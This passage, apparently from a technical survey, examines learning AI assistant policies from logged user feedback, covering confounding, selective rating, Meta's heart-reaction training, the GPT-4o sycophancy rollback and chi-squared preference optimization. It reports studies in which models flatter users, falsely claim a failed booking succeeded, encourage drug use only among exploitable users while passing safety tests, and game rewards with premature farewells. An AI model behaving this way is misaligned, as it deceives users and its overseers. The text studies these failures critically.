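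Ozolcer and Bae described each reply by two choices: which tool the assistant used, if any (web search, code or email), and whether it answered concisely or in detail. They fitted a separate behaviour model for each choice and multiplied the two predicted probabilities to get the propensity. On average, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools.

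A gap of 0.157 is large because the weights are calculated by dividing by the predicted probability. If the true probability of a web search is 0.36 and the model predicts 0.20, the weight for a policy that always searches is 5 instead of 2.8. Ozolcer and Bae capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, or about one turn in the log. A cap that high does not correct moderate errors like this one.

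Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, at 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one, but their 95% intervals overlap (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198, respectively). Always using a tool also scored slightly lower than never using one on both the unweighted objective measure and user satisfaction. It scored higher only in the total, which weights these parts by the user's health literacy.

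The estimates also suggested that heavy tool use harms people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The seven users were split into four groups, with fewer than two people per group on average, so this result is at most a reason to look for such differences in a larger study.

Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn separately, given the conversation so far, and do not claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's value over a long conversation. They acknowledge that the imperfect tool model can bias the results. They still consider the procedure stable enough to guide the next version of an assistant, which seems optimistic for a sample of this size.

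A behaviour model can be perfectly calibrated and still give the wrong probabilities. In the example with two system prompts, a model that predicts 0.10 for everyone is perfectly calibrated because the assistant asked 10% of the time overall, but it is wrong for each group of customers. In the health study, replies that used a tool had an average rating of 4.02, and the others 4.38. Users may have disliked the tools, or the assistant may have used tools for harder questions. Calibration cannot distinguish these explanations if the log does not record how hard the question was.

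### When users choose the model

A user's hurry can affect a language model's reply only if something in the model's input indicates it. If the developer records every input, the model's choice of reply therefore cannot depend on anything hidden. Hospital records don't guarantee this, because a doctor's choice of treatment can depend on things nobody wrote down. Assistant logs lose the guarantee too when people make part of the choice, for example when users pick which model answers. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study this kind of confounding in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*.

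Suppose a service offers a concise model and a thorough one. Half of the users prefer short answers and would give the concise model an average rating of 0.9 and the thorough one 0.6. The other half would give them 0.3 and 0.7. Across all users, the concise model's value is 0.60 and the thorough model's is 0.65. If users choose their model and 80% of each group pick the one they like better, the concise model's average rating in the log is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the thorough model's is 0.68. Both averages are higher than the models' values, and they rank the two models in the wrong order.

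Pessimism does not correct this. With the uncertainty penalty from the first section, the lower bounds are:

| Ratings per model | Uncertainty penalty | Lower bound, concise (true value 0.60) | Lower bound, thorough (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

A larger log shrinks the uncertainty penalty but not the bias. With 50 ratings, the penalty happens to be large enough to cover the concise model's bias of 0.18. With 100,000 ratings, both supposed lower bounds are above the true values, and the developer confidently chooses the worse model.

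### A small experiment and replayed outputs

A randomized experiment removes the bias because it assigns models at random instead of letting users choose. But an experiment interferes with the service, so it is usually small. With 200 ratings per model, the confidence interval has a half-width of 0.096, too wide to detect a difference of 0.05. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore combine a large log, a small experiment, and replays, in which each model writes new outputs for stored prompts.

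The experiment provides a scoring rule r(x, m), the average rating that randomly assigned users give to output m in context x. The replays show which outputs each model tends to write. Then

value of model a in context x = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that a writes for x.

Averaging this over all contexts gives the model's overall value. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replays are enough to identify these values, and that their design cannot identify them without randomization, however large the log is. The log can make the estimates more precise, but the comparison would be valid without it.

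The proof also assumes that the replays use all the inputs that affected the original system, so they depend on the same complete record as propensities do. The experiment must cover the same population of contexts, and it must include the models under comparison and the kinds of output they write. Users must also judge a given text the same way whichever model wrote it, which may not hold if they see the model's name or if one model is noticeably slower. By the same argument, one could score a new model if all its outputs resemble those in the experiment, but the argument doesn't extend to behaviour the experiment didn't test.

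Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining the data. In the main test, 20 systems summarized 48 news articles, and a language model graded the summaries. Because the researchers had a grade for every summary, they could simulate logs in which different types of user favoured different systems. They measured the average loss from recommending a system other than the best one for each article.

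| Method | Logged ratings | Randomized ratings | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 2,000 | – | 0.0128 |
| Log only | 20,000 | – | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only, first set of runs | – | 20 | 0.0170 |
| Experiment only, first set of runs | – | 200 | 0.0121 |
| Experiment only, second set of runs | – | 20 | 0.0140 |
| Experiment only, second set of runs | – | 200 | 0.0118 |

Increasing the number of randomized ratings tenfold clearly improved the result, while the same increase in logged ratings barely changed it. The two sets of runs that used only randomized ratings differ only by chance, so a gap of 0.003 between methods with 20 randomized ratings means little. A method that pools both sources, with a weight chosen by cross-validation on the randomized ratings, had the best average rank across 48 settings, but its lead was small compared with the noise.

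Using the log alone worked surprisingly well for choosing a system. This is possible because confounding can inflate all the ratings without changing which system is best for an article. The log was less useful for estimating how good each system was. With 20,000 logged ratings, the typical error in a system's estimated value was 0.048. Correcting the estimates with 100 randomized ratings reduced the error only to 0.046, but using 800 reduced it to 0.031.

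Jin and Syrgkanis ran a simulation in which they knew the true values. With 20,000 logged and 20 randomized ratings, pooling the two sets did best at every strength of confounding. With 100 randomized ratings, using only the randomized ratings did best at every strength except zero. No method did best in every test, and on a benchmark of code patches the ranking changed with how much the reward depended on whether the patch fixed the bug. All these tests used simulated user choices, and Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any decision with a live randomized test.

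Such an experiment is milder than live exploration if it only randomizes between models that users can already choose. A developer who rules out all randomization has to rely on the assumptions described below.

### Why long conversations are harder

Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their theorem to a single exchange. They assume that, given the prompt and the model, the output does not depend on the user's hidden state. This assumption is reasonable for one reply, because two people who send the same prompt to the same model get outputs from the same distribution.

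It fails over ten turns. An impatient user might answer the first clarifying question with "just fix it", and the assistant's replies then become shorter. If that user leaves a low rating, short replies and low ratings will occur together in the data even though impatience caused both. Assigning models at random doesn't prevent this. One can still compare the randomized models fairly by their average ratings, but can no longer learn a scoring rule from the text of whole conversations. Replays fail too, because nobody knows how the user would have answered a different first reply.

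A developer could treat each turn as a separate exchange, with the conversation so far as its context. The assumption then holds for that turn if the experiment randomizes the model there. This measures the value of one reply, but not how that reply changes the rest of the conversation.

Hidden user state makes learning harder even without confounding. Suppose the assistant does not know whether a user is a beginner, but the log contains everything it based its replies on. The importance weights are then correct, but the latest message no longer contains all the relevant information, so a good policy has to consider the whole history, and the weights are multiplied together over all the turns.

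Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, ask whether this problem can be avoided in POMDPs, which are decision processes with a hidden state. Earlier methods avoid it for policies that use only the latest observation. For policies that use the whole history, Zhang and Jiang prove that no method that checks the new policy's choices only on logged histories can avoid it.

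Their proof uses an example that translates into a conversation with 20 decisions. At each one, the old assistant was equally likely to answer or ask. Two new policies both answer at the first 19 decisions. At the last, one answers and succeeds, while the other asks and fails. The two policies behave identically after any history that contains a question, so a logged conversation can be used to distinguish them only if it begins with 19 answers, which happens about once in 524,000 conversations.

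A developer who has a model of the user can avoid this problem by running both policies in the model and observing the results. Zhang and Jiang show that this approach can work in general without the amount of data growing exponentially with the number of turns, provided that the set of candidate models contains the true one and the observations reveal enough about the hidden state.

For an assistant, the second condition is hard to meet. A language model's replies depend on the whole conversation, and when the old policy depends on the history, the guarantee requires each observation on its own to be informative about the current state. If users show confusion only several turns after it begins, the guarantee doesn't apply. It is not known whether any method can handle that case efficiently, and Zhang and Jiang suspect that none can.

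They also found that the guarantee can fail even when a model reproduces the observable data. In one example, a candidate model generates exactly the right observations under every policy but has the wrong set of hidden states. A user simulator that writes realistic messages may therefore still be a poor basis for evaluating a policy.

### Assumptions in place of randomization

Without an experiment, a developer needs another source of information about the hidden factor. In *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can verify from offline data that there is no unmeasured confounding. Their method uses two *proxies*, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden state.

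The first proxy must be related to the hidden state but not directly connected to the action. In a conversation log, it might be how fast the user typed, if this had no influence on which model answered. The second is the previous observation and action, which may affect the current reward only through the current state. A user's lingering annoyance at the previous reply would violate this condition unless it counts as part of the hidden state. The proxies must also distinguish all the relevant hidden states, a condition called *completeness*. Completeness fails if, for example, there are three kinds of user and the proxies separate only two.

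Another option is an *instrumental variable*, which changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no common cause with the outcome. Suppose a server overload sometimes moves users from the thorough model to the concise one. Overloads could serve as an instrument if they affect all kinds of users equally, but not if they also slow the replies, because users might then give lower ratings for the delay.

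Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine such methods with pessimism. They use instruments and proxies to express each action's value in terms of recorded data, calculate how uncertain that value is, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value. For simple linear models, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does without confounding, but only if the identifying assumptions are true. The penalty covers errors in estimating the corrected value but does not protect against an invalid instrument.

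When no instrument or proxy is credible, developers can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the decision. In the example of the two models, the concise one leads by 0.10 in the log. If hidden differences between users could distort each average by 0.05 in either direction, that lead could be entirely spurious. A cautious developer could subtract an allowance for this distortion as well as the uncertainty penalty. The allowance would have to be set by judgement, and collecting more conversations of the same kind would not justify reducing it.

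## Turning user reactions into a reward

The calculations so far have assumed that a thumbs-up measures the quality of the reply. The equivalent assumption was reasonable for the sepsis records, where Zhang and colleagues based the reward on the SOFA score. That score is only a stand-in for recovery, but hospital staff calculate it from measurements such as blood pressure and creatinine, which a treatment can't improve just by pleasing the patient.

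The developer of an assistant has to infer the reward from what users do. A few leave ratings, while others write a follow-up such as "no, the other column" or come back the next day, perhaps because they liked the answer or because it didn't work. The uncertainty penalty deals with errors in the reward caused by noise in these reactions, but not with errors caused by users choosing which answers to rate or favouring answers that please them.

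### Noise, selective rating and flattery

Noise from users pressing the wrong button, or rating the same reply differently on different days, averages out over many ratings. Suppose one user in ten presses the wrong button, whatever the reply. In the spreadsheet example, the approval of strategy B (asking first) would fall from 0.66 to 0.63 and that of strategy A (answering at once) from 0.62 to 0.60. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.040 to 0.032, so the developer needs about 1.6 times as many ratings to detect it. Until the log is large enough, the penalty guards against acting on an average that is high by chance.

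More data does not help when the decision to rate depends on the user's opinion. Statisticians call such ratings *missing not at random*. Suppose a reply satisfies 70% of users, and 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Out of 1,000 users, 14 leave a thumbs-up and 30 a thumbs-down, so the average rating is 0.32 instead of 0.70. In general,

odds of a thumbs-up among the ratings = odds that a user is satisfied × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users).

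Average ratings rank strategies correctly if the ratio between satisfied and dissatisfied users' rating rates is the same for every strategy, but it probably varies. A satisfied user who receives a formula may click thumbs-up, while one who receives a clarifying question simply answers it. Suppose strategy A satisfies 60% of users and strategy B satisfies 70%. Under both, 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, but 2% of satisfied users do so after A and only 1% after B. The average rating is then 0.375 for A and 0.318 for B, even though B satisfies more users. With 50,000 ratings of each, both confidence intervals have a half-width of 0.006, so a pessimistic method still picks A.

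Even if every user left a rating and none pressed the wrong button, the ratings could favour the wrong reply, because people sometimes like replies that do not serve them. A language model that agrees with users, flatters them and avoids telling them unwelcome things is usually called *sycophantic*. Suppose strategy D praises the user's spreadsheet and accepts whatever diagnosis the user proposes. It has an average rating of 0.72 over 50,000 rated uses, but it solves the problem only half the time. D's lower bound is 0.714, far above A's 0.60. If the developer cares about solved problems, the ratings overstate D by 0.22, about 36 times the half-width of 0.006. A heavier penalty would increase D's lead, because A has only 5,000 uses and so its lower bound falls about three times as much as D's for every increase in the multiplier.

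### Estimating who rates

We can't determine how satisfied the silent users are from counts of ratings. The 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down above are consistent with 70% of users being satisfied, if 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave ratings. They are equally consistent with 30% being satisfied, if those rates are 4.7% and 4.3%.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested several ways around this problem. They took about 10,000 replies that GPT-4 had already scored, so they knew that 62.5% were good by GPT-4's standard. They then simulated user ratings, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, depending on the topic.

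| Method | Estimated share of good replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26% | – |
| Weighting by each topic's rating rate | 38% | – |
| Model in which rating does not depend on satisfaction within a topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| Model of who rates, with vague assumptions about the rates | 30% | 14–53% |
| Model of who rates, with informed assumptions about the rates | 55% | 38–72% |

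The informed model uses a prior that roughly 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. Its interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions but was typically 40 points wide, which is too wide for choosing between two decent assistants. The model in the third row gave intervals about 6 points wide that missed the true value all 50 times.

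The test favoured the informed model because the simulated rating rates were centred close to the values it assumed. Morandi and Viswanathan write that an operator can read these values off any feedback channel, which seems doubtful. In the example above, a dashboard would show 2.1 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, while dissatisfied users are in fact five times as likely to rate. To calculate the second number from the first, the operator has to know what share of users are satisfied. The correction can also increase the error. When the researchers simulated users whose satisfaction did not affect whether they rated, the informed model was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5.

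A developer could instead ask a random sample of users for a rating. This is not live exploration, since the assistant's replies stay the same. Some users will still not answer. If 40% do and 70% of them are positive, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 28% to 88% without further assumptions. This is still narrower than the range when only one user in a thousand volunteers a rating, which is almost 0% to 100%.

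### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta trained an assistant on reactions this sparse. The researchers used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up. These correlations may arise because people who enjoy chatbots both give more hearts and come back more often.

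Han and colleagues built a training set of a million replies from the log, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They increased the share of replies with hearts to 10% and counted every reply without a heart as a negative example. They then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart.

Treating silence as a negative makes the reward depend on when users choose to react. If half of all replies please the user and only pleased users give hearts, 99.8% of pleased users stay silent, so a missing heart is almost no evidence about the reply's quality. The model mostly learns to predict when users react. Users reacted more in personal conversations, and often at the end as a friendly way to close. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

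Given one later reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. Part of this success probably comes from recognising the kind of conversation, which doesn't help in training, where the model has to choose between replies to the same message. Han and colleagues tested this concern on a public dataset of paired replies. A reward model trained on only one reply from each pair lost about 3% in accuracy compared with one trained on both. But annotators had judged every reply in that dataset, so the test did not cover the problem of users not reacting.

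The scores also predicted live results. Across ten versions of the assistant, a version's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried it. With only ten points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. However, nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts. The correlation also shows only that the model predicts hearts, not that replies with more hearts are better.

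Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The score used in training gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' comparisons, 0.3 to a safety reward, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to predicted hearts, depending on the version. At each step, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. A penalty on KL divergence limited how far the model could move from the original. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

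| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one person can send many. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was concentrated in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change in the replies was a more cheerful tone.

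If the helpfulness scores are on the usual scale for models trained on comparisons, the loss of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the version without hearts about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained. For helpfulness, that is roughly true of the middle version but not of the version with the most weight on hearts.

That version also learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" before the user had finished, and it sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version not trained on them.

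The KL penalty did little to stop this because the change barely increases the divergence. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% can add as little as about 0.017, whereas some of the training runs mentioned earlier exceeded 25. An uncertainty penalty would probably not have stopped it either, since the log contained many farewells. The training set-up may have contributed, because each reward had its own prompts. On the prompts used to train for hearts, no helpfulness score counted against a premature goodbye.

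The reward model also often gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### The GPT-4o update

A few months before Meta's paper, OpenAI withdrew a model it had trained partly on user ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive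 actions.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. None of the offline tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and their results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it probably had the same bias as the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

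The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

We can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without that reward. The evidence on testing is firmer, because even a live trial with real users, which an offline developer lacks, produced a wrong result when it measured approval.

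### How people rate flattery

Controlled experiments give an idea of how large the bias is. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is twice the gap between asking first and answering at once in the spreadsheet example. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, with 2,405 participants across three experiments.

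Participants may have had nothing to compare their assistant with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that did allow a comparison. In it, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

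Making an assistant more flattering does not always raise its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an unmodified model with three versions of it, one instructed to be "objective" and two instructed to be sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four. On a five-point satisfaction scale, they rated the objective version about 0.6 points lower than the unmodified one. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users a great deal.

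A developer who starts from an agreeable assistant might therefore find that candour lowers ratings more than extra flattery raises them. But the instructions also changed the assistants' warmth, so Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the objective version's tone. If it was the tone, a developer could make a candid assistant more popular without making it less accurate. The participants were also discussing matters of opinion, so nobody knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

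Ratings from a real service show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to look for *disempowerment potential* in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A conversation had this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs or if the user was handing over personal value judgements or decisions. Such conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. The share was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that were not true to their values, and these users often expressed regret.

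This comparison is observational, so we don't know how the same people would have rated a different reply. People who rate conversations are also not typical users. Still, the comparison suggests that ratings reflect a harm only when the user has noticed it.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

In the studies above, the assistant's behaviour did not depend on the ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained the assistant towards whatever behaviour earned approval. They started with a small Llama model that had safety training, collected ratings from simulated users, trained the model on those ratings, and repeated the last two steps several times.

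In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Simulated users gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned an error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to give it.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information, encouraged only them, and gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

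The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment does not show how common such users are. It also used fresh replies in every round, whereas in a fixed log from a safety-trained assistant, encouragement to take drugs would be rare and an uncertainty penalty would count against it. That protection weakens if the developer releases the new assistant, logs its conversations and trains again. Once a log of 50,000 rated conversations contains 1,000 in which the assistant encouraged drug use among a vulnerable 2% of users, the half-width for that behaviour is only 0.043.

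### Correcting the reward

One remedy is to combine user reactions with other rewards. In Meta's test, a small weight on hearts reduced helpfulness only slightly but brought only a third of the gain. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would rule out most premature goodbyes, but they have not tested it. The other rewards also have to penalise the unwanted behaviour. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited disempowering answers. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of such answers. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

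Another remedy is to wait for a later outcome, as OpenAI proposed when it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Return visits are a poor choice, because Cheng and colleagues found that people were also more willing to return to the sycophantic assistant. Measuring such outcomes also takes a lot of data. A developer needs about 74,000 users for each strategy to estimate the return rate to within half a percentage point. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a reply than a heart reaction is.

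Outcomes that depend less on the user's opinion look more promising as rewards, such as whether a corrected formula is still in the spreadsheet a week later. A user who was flattered into accepting a wrong formula may have found the mistake by then. These outcomes can still fail as rewards, as when Cursor's coding model found ways to exploit a reward based on what users did with its edits. Many conversations, including most personal advice, leave no such outcome to measure.

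Expert audits can measure the bias directly. Experts judge a random sample of all logged replies, rated or not, without seeing the users' ratings. For the flattering strategy D, suppose experts check 400 replies and find that half solved the problem. The half-width is 0.068, so the true share is at most about 0.57, and the users' average of 0.72 is too high by at least 0.15. The developer learns more from these 400 judgements than from the 50,000 ratings. Because the sample is random, it also avoids the problem of selective rating.

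The audit's half-width can serve as the uncertainty penalty, and it shrinks only when experts check more replies. Using the half-width of the 50,000 ratings instead would make the penalty far too small.

There is little evidence for audits. In the GPT-4o case, some expert testers noticed that something was wrong when the other checks had not detected it, but this is only one case, and the testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy. Experts may also miss things that only the user knows, as the study of user complaints in the first section suggested.

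Williams and colleagues also tried using a language model as a cheaper substitute for experts. They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, using several versions of the instructions. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

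## Training a language model with an uncertainty penalty

POLAR subtracts a penalty from the reward of each action on a short list, but a language model can write too many replies to list. Its penalty has to come from something a program can compute for any reply, such as how much several reward models disagree or how far the new model is from the old one.

### An early attempt with logged chats

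Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried both in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They let people chat online with more than 40 small dialogue models and logged 14,232 pairs of a user's message and the bot's reply. The researchers computed rewards for positive sentiment, long conversations and laughter (the number of "ha"s) from what people typed next. They also rewarded the bot for asking questions.

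Each word counted as an action, so the bot chose from 20,000 actions at every step. A network estimated the total reward that would follow each possible word. To make the estimates cautious, Jaques and colleagues ran the network several times, each time with random parts switched off (dropout), and used the lowest result. The runs tend to disagree most where the log holds little data, so the lowest result there is well below the average. They also added a KL penalty, which lowered the reward of any word that the new bot used more often than a model pre-trained on ordinary dialogue did.

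Ninety paid participants then tried the trained bots online and rated them on seven-point scales. For quality, the bot with neither safeguard scored 1.87, the bot with only the cautious estimates scored 1.85, and a bot with the KL penalty scored 2.38. The bot with neither safeguard asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens, because that was the easiest way to collect reward. The bots with the KL penalty kept to realistic language and became more polite and cheerful.

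In this test, staying close to the pre-trained model helped, but the uncertainty estimate by itself made no detectable difference. The KL-penalised bots drew more positive reactions than the pre-trained model, but their quality ratings were no better. The highest quality score of any bot in the comparison was 2.60 out of 7. Jaques and colleagues blamed the rewards, which did not capture everything that makes a conversation good.

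The bot that scored 2.60 used a different reference for its KL penalty, a weighted average of the models that had produced the log. Its lead is within the margin of error, but the choice of reference matters in principle, because distance from a model indicates coverage only if that model wrote the logged replies. A developer whose log spans three versions of an assistant should measure distance from the mixture of all three.

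### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

The most direct translation of POLAR's penalty trains the policy to maximise the average of

r̂(h, a) − c u(h, a)

where r̂ is the reward model's score for reply a after history h, u is an estimate of how wrong that score could be, and c sets the degree of pessimism. One way to get u is to train several reward models from different random starting points and measure how much their scores vary.

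Suppose five models give a coaching reply scores of 0.95, 0.60, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.80. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so with c = 2 the penalized score is 0.41. If the same models give a clarifying question a mean score of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.02, its penalized score is 0.62, and it ranks above the coaching reply.

If an unusual reply resembles common ones, the models can give it similar scores, which keeps the penalty small. But the method works only if the models' scores differ wherever they are wrong, and they may not, because all the models are trained on the same log. If the log's ratings favour flattery, all five models will probably give flattery high scores. Training also searches for replies with a high penalised score, so it tends to find the ones that all five models overrate.

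As with POLAR, the coverage guarantee holds only if u is a valid bound for every reply the search can reach, and the proofs for linear models do not extend to a neural network that learns its own features. The extra computation is moderate, since each reply needs five scores instead of one.

### Why the choice of distance matters

A developer can avoid estimating u by penalising the new policy for moving away from the old one. Let w be the importance weight of a reply. Two common objectives are

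KL: average of r̂ − β ln w

chi-squared: average of r̂ − β w

where both averages run over the replies that the new policy writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

On the spreadsheet log, w is 13.5 for "always ask first" and 1,351 for "always coach". The chi-squared penalty is therefore 100 times as large for coaching as for asking, in line with the log, which contains 400 uses of asking and 4 of coaching. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of w, which is 2.6 for asking and 7.2 for coaching, so it is less than three times as large for coaching.

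The difference is much larger with free text. If a policy gives probability 0.5 to a reply that previously had a probability of 0.0001, that reply adds 0.5 × ln 5,000, or about 4.3, to the KL divergence and 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500, to the chi-squared measure.

The larger number is a better guide to the risk. Suppose the reward model scores every reply correctly except this one, which it overrates by a full point. A test on the old assistant's replies would hardly reveal the error, since the mean squared error is only 0.0001. But the new policy writes this reply half of the time, so the reward model overrates the policy by 0.5. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, base their method on the general relation, which in its simplest form is

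average error under the new policy ≤ √( C × mean squared error on the old assistant's replies )

where C is the average of w under the new policy, the chi-squared measure. Here the right-hand side is √(2,500 × 0.0001) = 0.5, which is exactly the error. If the reply had been a hundred times rarer, its contribution to C would also have been a hundred times larger, but its contribution to the KL divergence would have risen only from 4.3 to 6.6.

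Subtracting βC therefore acts as an uncertainty penalty, and the three-term argument for POLAR applies again. If ε is the square root of the mean squared error, the shortfall against a comparison policy with coverage C* is at most

√C* ε + βC* + ε² / 4β.

With ε = 0.01, C* = 2 and the best β (about 0.0035), this comes to 0.028. It does not depend on the coverage of any other policy. The last term limits how much errors in the reward model can still distort the search after the penalty, and it grows as β shrinks.

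### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues added this penalty to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt. Instead of using a separate reward model, DPO treats β ln w as the reward of a reply and adjusts the language model until the preferred reply in each pair tends to have the higher reward. Their method, χPO, replaces β ln w with β(w + ln w). The w term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

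This small change in the program greatly reduces how far the model can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, DPO's target policy can make a reply up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. With χPO, the limit is about 11 times, ignoring constants.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four possible replies to one prompt. Half of the time, the old model writes a decent reply with a reward of 0.5, and almost all the rest of the time it writes a useless one. The other two replies are very rare. One is excellent and the other useless, but the learner has no information about which is which unless they appear in the log. If the log holds 10,000 pairs of replies and each rare reply has a probability of 1 in 20,000, about one log in seven contains neither, and the learner may then pick the useless one.

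With β = 0.05, DPO's target gives the wrong rare reply a probability of 69%, while χPO's gives it about 0.05%. With β = 0.1, both do well: compared with the decent reply, DPO's target loses about 0.01 and χPO's about 0.02. DPO would therefore work in this example if β were chosen carefully, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that it fails at every β in a more elaborate version.

For χPO they prove a single-policy guarantee, with a shortfall at most proportional to √(C*/n) for n pairs. The guarantee makes several assumptions:

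- The pairs come from the reference model, and the set of candidate models contains the ideal penalised policy.
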